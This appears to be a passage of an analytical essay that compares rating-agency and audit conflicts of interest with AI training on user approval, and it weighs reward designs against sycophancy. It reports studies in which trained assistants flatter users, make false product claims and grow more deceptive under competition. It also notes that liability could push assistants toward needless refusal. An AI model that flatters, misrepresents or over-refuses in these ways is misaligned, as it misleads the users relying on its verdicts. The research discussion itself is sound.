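The first case shows that a company can let in an evaluator who finds real faults. Neither case shows whether evaluators soften their conclusions to be invited back, and testing that would require an independent measure of what they should have found. It is still reasonable to think they might. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites Meredith Whittaker's point that researchers who rely on a company's resources face pressure to avoid findings that could endanger future access, even if nobody censors them.

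Adan and colleagues examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI, along with three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. They distinguished control over what to test from control over the computers, data, funding and model access needed to run the tests. Evaluators who controlled only what to test had at most partial independence. This follows partly from their definition, which counted an evaluator as independent only if it could run and continue its work without anyone else's approval. But the distinction is useful for judging payment reforms. Replacing a company's fee with a philanthropic grant makes an evaluator's income more secure, but the company can still refuse to let it test the next model.

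Charnock and colleagues want the terms of access settled before an assessment begins. Evaluators would see what company staff doing similar work can see, and the company would have to explain any refusal. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but it could not remove findings just because it disliked them.

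The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting evaluators with this kind of access. These commitments are voluntary, so a company that dislikes a report could end the arrangement or choose a different evaluator next time. Inspectors of American banks and nuclear plants have a legal right of entry, so they keep their access after a critical report.

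## Which reforms carry over to AI training

In the earlier cases, the need for someone's approval affected evaluators by very different amounts:

| Case | Whose approval counted | How errors could come to light | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P's corporate ratings after 1974 | Issuers | Defaults over many years | Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category |
| CDO ratings before 2008 | A few large arrangers | Hardly at all until the crisis | AAA share 12 percentage points above the agency's own model |
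| Private ratings for life insurers | Insurers | Defaults, but few outsiders see the ratings | One to three notches |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Factories | Hardly at all before the back-checks | Compliance overstated by 29 percentage points |
| Meta's assistant trained on hearts | Users | Annotators' scores before release | 28% more hearts; nobody measured accuracy |

The effect was fairly small in ordinary corporate debt, where the bonds were simple and investors could look back on decades of defaults. It was larger where a few clients could take a lot of business elsewhere, or where nobody repeated the measurement. An assistant judging a business plan is much like Gujarat's auditors before the reform, because hardly anyone checks its verdict. But the pressure on the assistant comes from the average of many users' reactions, so no single user can threaten it as an arranger could threaten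 an analyst. The developer also decides how much those reactions count.

### One business plan under three rewards

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether her bakery plan is sound. The bakery has only a 30% chance of staying open for a year, mainly because the rent is high. The assistant can tell her this, or it can praise the plan and put the chance at 70%.

If the developer trains on users' immediate reactions, the kinder answer probably gets the higher reward. Suppose users choose it 59% of the time, as Chatbot Arena's voters did with the more agreeable of two answers. The reward model then scores it 0.36 points higher, whether the bakery thrives or closes.

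Now suppose strangers compare the two answers and 60% prefer the frank one. The frank answer then scores 0.41 points higher, so training pushes the assistant toward frankness. But the strangers know only what the user wrote. If she owns the building and forgot to mention it, the criticism about rent is mistaken, and the strangers are rewarding it.

The developer could instead wait a year, ask whether the bakery is open, and score the forecast with the Brier rule. The penalty is (*p* − *z*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *z* is 1 if the bakery is open and 0 if it has closed:

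| Forecast | Penalty if open (30% chance) | Penalty if closed (70% chance) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The honest forecast scores better by 0.16 on average, the square of the 40-point exaggeration. But three in ten bakeries survive, and for those the flattering forecast scores better. The developer would need about 21 such plans with independent outcomes before the honest forecast's advantage exceeded two standard errors. If the exaggeration were only 10 points, the developer would need about 340.

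Few users will report back after a year. If one in ten does, a developer that also keeps rewarding approval must multiply the Brier penalty by about 23 before the honest forecast scores higher than the flattering one. Even then, a forecast of 50% could score higher than both, because halving the exaggeration cuts the penalty by three-quarters but may lose only half of the extra approval.

The user may also abandon the bakery because of the frank answer, leaving no outcome to check. The Brier reward is never above zero, so if the developer counts a missing outcome as zero, the assistant scores best by talking everyone out of their plans. If the developer excludes abandoned plans, the assistant gets no feedback on the good ones it discouraged. Or the user may take the advice and find a cheaper shop. If the bakery survives as a result, the forecast looks wrong even though the criticism was right.

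### Raters with nothing at stake

Audit firms in Gujarat reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants that had not chosen them. Those plants also had back-checks and fixed fees, which may account for some of the difference. The closest equivalent in AI training to having someone other than the plant choose the auditor is to train on strangers' choices instead of the choices of the user who received the advice.

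*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests why having someone other than the user judge the answers could help even if users don't want flattery. Users who believe something false tend to prefer answers that agree with them, because those answers look correct. A stranger judging the same answers may not share the mistake. The paper conjectures, but does not test, that assistants become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers.

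Evaluators who don't know a user can miss dangers that depend on that user's circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score the safety of three assistants' answers to questions about health and money. The judge scored each answer once without knowing the user's circumstances and once knowing them. For users with several serious problems at once, such as debt and chronic illness, the average score fell from 5 out of 7 to 3 when the judge knew about those problems.

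Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, but this did not close the gap, whether they chose facts that people said they would probably mention or facts that professionals considered most relevant. An AI judge may mark an answer down because a profile emphasizes someone's troubles, and the researchers did not formally check its scores against those of human experts. But a human expert who knew nothing about the user would also find it hard to judge whether an answer suited that person.

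A developer could show raters more of the user's circumstances, though the user would lose some privacy. The assistant would need the same information to give good advice, but in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, giving models a profile of the user made them agree more often when they should not have.

### Leaving approval out of the reward

Gujarat paid its auditors a flat fee from a central pool, whatever they reported. A developer can do something similar by leaving user satisfaction and retention out of the reward. This is easier than reforming an industry's fees, because the developer decides what goes into the reward.

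User approval can still shape the assistant if the developer uses A/B tests to decide which model to release. The assistant also needs some other reward for being right, just as Gujarat's auditors needed back-checks as well as a flat fee.

Users' reactions also contain useful corrections. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions (2026)* describes a way to learn from the messages people send after an answer. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains, the method shows the model the complaint, checks which words of its original answer have become less likely, and trains the model to avoid them. This works well when the user is right that the answer broke an instruction. But if the user responds to criticism with "No, my plan is excellent", the same method could teach the model to back down.

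A developer can also keep approval in the reward and subtract a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic. In the bakery example, that penalty is 0.36 points, which equals the extra reward for the kinder answer, so this stage of training doesn't change the odds of the two answers.

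The paper also tests how often such a penalty would be needed, using factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

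The penalty has two weaknesses. First, it stops preference training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the model already had, and Yang and colleagues found that small open models had acquired much of their sycophancy before that stage. Second, it needs a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' AI grader matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 275 of 299 answers (92%). That is accurate enough for measuring a model, but a model trained against the grader may learn to exploit its errors.

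Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of a chatbot's arguments supporting the user's leaning predicted the chatbot's effect on decisions better than its flattering language did. This suggests that developers should penalise one-sided answers rather than a friendly tone.

Developers can also compare a model's feedback on the same work with and without the user's claim to have written it, which requires neither strangers nor known outcomes. Naveed and Fain did this with arguments, mathematical work and poems. With no special instructions, the model was kinder to the supposed author in 79.5% of the comparisons that were not ties. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced this to 64.4%. A developer could directly penalise the difference in feedback between the two versions. This would not catch an error that appears in both, such as overestimating every bakery.

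### Feedback after the consequences

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because engineers could repeat a measurement within days. To check advice without a long wait, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated its consequences in *RLHS*.

The researchers trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. The chatbot had a table of each option's features, but the user did not. Another AI model played the user, chose an option and rated the service. In one version it gave its rating straight after the conversation, and in the other it first learned how its choice had turned out. Choosing an option that lacked something the user required scored −1, and choosing nothing scored 0. Choosing a suitable option scored up to 1, with the full point for the cheapest.

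With immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the average value of the choices fell below zero. With feedback after the outcome, both rose. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two products had the 8K screen resolution a customer wanted, when neither did. *Machine Bullshit (2025)* reports that, in further tests, the models Liang's team had trained on immediate feedback had become more indifferent to the truth.

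Liang's team then had 200 people shop with the help of one chatbot or the other:

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two groups were about equally satisfied until they learned whether the product met their needs, so honesty barely reduced approval of the second chatbot. That may be because the experiment assigned people their requirements, so the chatbot never had to criticise anyone's own ideas. When Naveed and Fain had people discuss their opinions with a model told to put accuracy first, it did lose approval.

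A table of features also made it easy to simulate the right outcome. No such table exists for a new bakery, so the simulated outcome would be a guess. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant still gains nothing by flattering the user, because the simulator predicts the outcome without using the conversation. This is an advantage over training on immediate approval, but it does not correct the simulator's mistakes. A simulator that overestimated bakeries' prospects, much as the agencies' models overestimated future house prices, would train the assistant to be too optimistic as well.

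Other researchers have trained models on real outcomes with little or no waiting. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used events that had already happened and hid from the model anything published after the forecast date. Training with Brier-style scoring improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance do happen. The model also outperformed one seven times its size.

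In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues let a model search for its own evidence on more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model's calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and it made fewer searches. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that asks a model about future events and rewards it once they happen. Accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved over eight days of training.

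A developer could do the same with old business plans whose outcomes are known. The assistant's verdict could not have led anyone to abandon or change those plans. However, archives probably contain few of the plans that people dropped. The model may also have read about some of the businesses during pre-training, a problem that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction (2026)* raises for settled questions. The survey also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise whatever happened. A model that forecasts well may still flatter the plan's author in conversation, so the reward must apply to the answer the user sees.

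Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose asking consenting users days or weeks later how things turned out. Developers would use the replies to evaluate the assistant and, once researchers had validated them, to train it. Training could then favour whole conversations that led to less regret. Using a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation would take fewer resources. Scoring single answers for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to see another person's side, would take the fewest, but someone would first have to show that these features predict good outcomes.

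A later rating helps only if the user has learned something in the meantime. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. Throughout the study, people assigned a sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than those assigned a neutral one did. They also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, so a survey at the end would still have favoured the sycophantic one.

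### More judges, or different ones

A second AAA rating did not indicate that a CDO was safe, and changing auditors every three years did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest. AI developers can take similar steps by using several raters or AI graders for each answer and replacing them from time to time.

AI developers have one advantage over investors, who see only the ratings an issuer publishes. A developer has every grader's judgment and can average them, which reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If every grader follows instructions that treat disagreement as unkind, averaging their judgments will still favor agreement, however many graders there are. Replacing the graders will not help unless the new ones have different instructions or training.

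A developer that uses several graders can also shop among them by reporting only the most favourable result. It can avoid this by choosing the graders before it sees the results.

### Telling users about the reward

Indian rating agencies had to disclose what issuers paid them for other services, but issuers that bought those services still received ratings that were too high. Anderson and colleagues want AI providers to disclose what each version of an assistant is optimised for, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term results. They also want providers to repeat their tests after each major update and publish whether the assistant has become more affirming.

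Researchers and journalists could use this information, but it would probably do less for users. An investor can compare thousands of bonds to work out how much to discount a rating, but someone who asks about one bakery can't tell whether "promising" means 70% or 30%. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the chatbot affected people who named flattery as a drawback of AI much as it affected everyone else. However, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI (2026)* describes users who noticed the flattery and then used the assistant only for practical tasks.

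Published scores could have more effect on developers. The GPT-5 release included a sycophancy score. If OpenAI reported the same measure for every model, it would have to explain any rise. A published score would stop being useful once the developer trained on the test.

### Separating verdicts from growth targets

Commercial pressure still affected credit ratings despite separate subsidiaries in India and American rules against involving sales staff. The equivalent of these reforms in an AI company would be to keep people responsible for user numbers out of decisions about the training reward and which model to release.

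The rule could fail even if everyone followed it. If the growth team runs the A/B tests and management treats the results as decisive, that team influences how models are judged without taking part in training. A separate team therefore needs the power to stop a release, which the OpenAI testers who had doubts in April 2025 lacked.

A developer could also separate its products. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them, with at least one widely available mode optimised for long-term well-being. Each mode could have its own reward, so that other people's wish for companionship would not shape the verdict given to a user who wanted candour. Anderson and colleagues warn that new instructions alone will not create these modes if the underlying model has learned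 to seek approval.

Users would also have to choose the candid mode, and the people who most need it may be among those who prefer not to use it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

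### Liability and competition

After the Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies easier to sue, they gave more companies junk ratings, and investors seem to have learned less from each downgrade. Liability for bad AI advice could similarly push developers towards assistants that hedge, refuse or discourage, because a user who loses her savings on a bakery can sue, while one who gives up a good idea will probably never know what she lost. Liability suits cases where errors are easy to prove and excessive caution is easy to see. For example, anyone can look up a tax rule to check the assistant's answer, and a refusal to answer would be obvious.

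Competition made rating agencies more generous where Fitch grew, and again when S&P tried to win back commercial mortgage deals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a similar effect in AI by training two small models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. An AI judge measured five kinds of harmful content in each model's writing, such as false claims about a product. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harmful content.

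Some of the increases were small. With one training method, a Llama model won about 56% of its sales contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The paper's headline figures of 6.3% more sales and 14.0% more deception come from two different training methods. The largest increase was in another model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches 56% of the time, so the gains extended beyond the simulation.

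These models were selling to an audience rather than judging its work, so the experiment is better evidence about deception than about flattery. Competition may leave assistants about as flattering as they are now if users dislike more candid assistants but do not want more flattering ones. Competition helps more where users can see mistakes quickly, as it did with stock analysts. For example, a coding assistant that praises broken programs will lose customers to one that fixes them.

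### How users differ from issuers

An issuer's only good reason to want an inaccurate rating is to pay less interest, but users can have good reasons to want warmth from a chatbot. Someone who shares a first poem, for example, may want encouragement and know that it is not a review. People in Ibrahim and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic chatbot because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. In a separate experiment, people rated a sycophantic chatbot no better than a neutral one for practical advice and new perspectives, so they were not necessarily mistaking comfort for good advice.

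Removing users' preferences from training altogether would therefore be a mistake. It would also be paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues try to meet that objection by making the well-being mode optional and letting users overrule it. The case for correction is stronger when a user asks for a verdict and intends to act on it, because she then relies on the assistant much as an investor relies on a rating. Unlike an issuer, she also bears the loss if the verdict is wrong, so she would often choose the honest answer if she could see a year ahead. Liang and colleagues' results from after people learned the outcome support this.

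Demand for flattery also seems to have a limit, which Conlon and Schwardmann call a bliss point. Issuers rarely reach such a limit, because a higher grade nearly always saves them money until they are at AAA. If users' demand levels off, a developer may need to give up only a fixed amount of approval to make its assistant candid, rather than resist pressure that keeps growing. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, however, participants' sense of being understood was still increasing after three weeks, so the limit may move as people get used to an assistant.

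Every bond is eventually repaid or defaults, so its rating can be checked, but many questions people ask an assistant have no outcome to check the answer against. Nobody will find out, for example, whether a user was right to end a friendship. Outcome checks could still cover a lot of what people ask. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want a chatbot's help with tasks that had a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral tasks. For questions that outcomes can't settle, developers have to rely on strangers' judgment or written principles, and both can favour agreement.

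The greatest practical difference is that an AI developer can change the reward itself. A regulator can change a rating agency's fees, audit its methods and fine it, but cannot remove the analysts' wish to keep a client. OpenAI took about a day to replace an update that flattered users. But the developer also earns money from users who enjoy the flattery, whereas the Gujarat court and the economists who reformed the audits had no stake in what the auditors reported.
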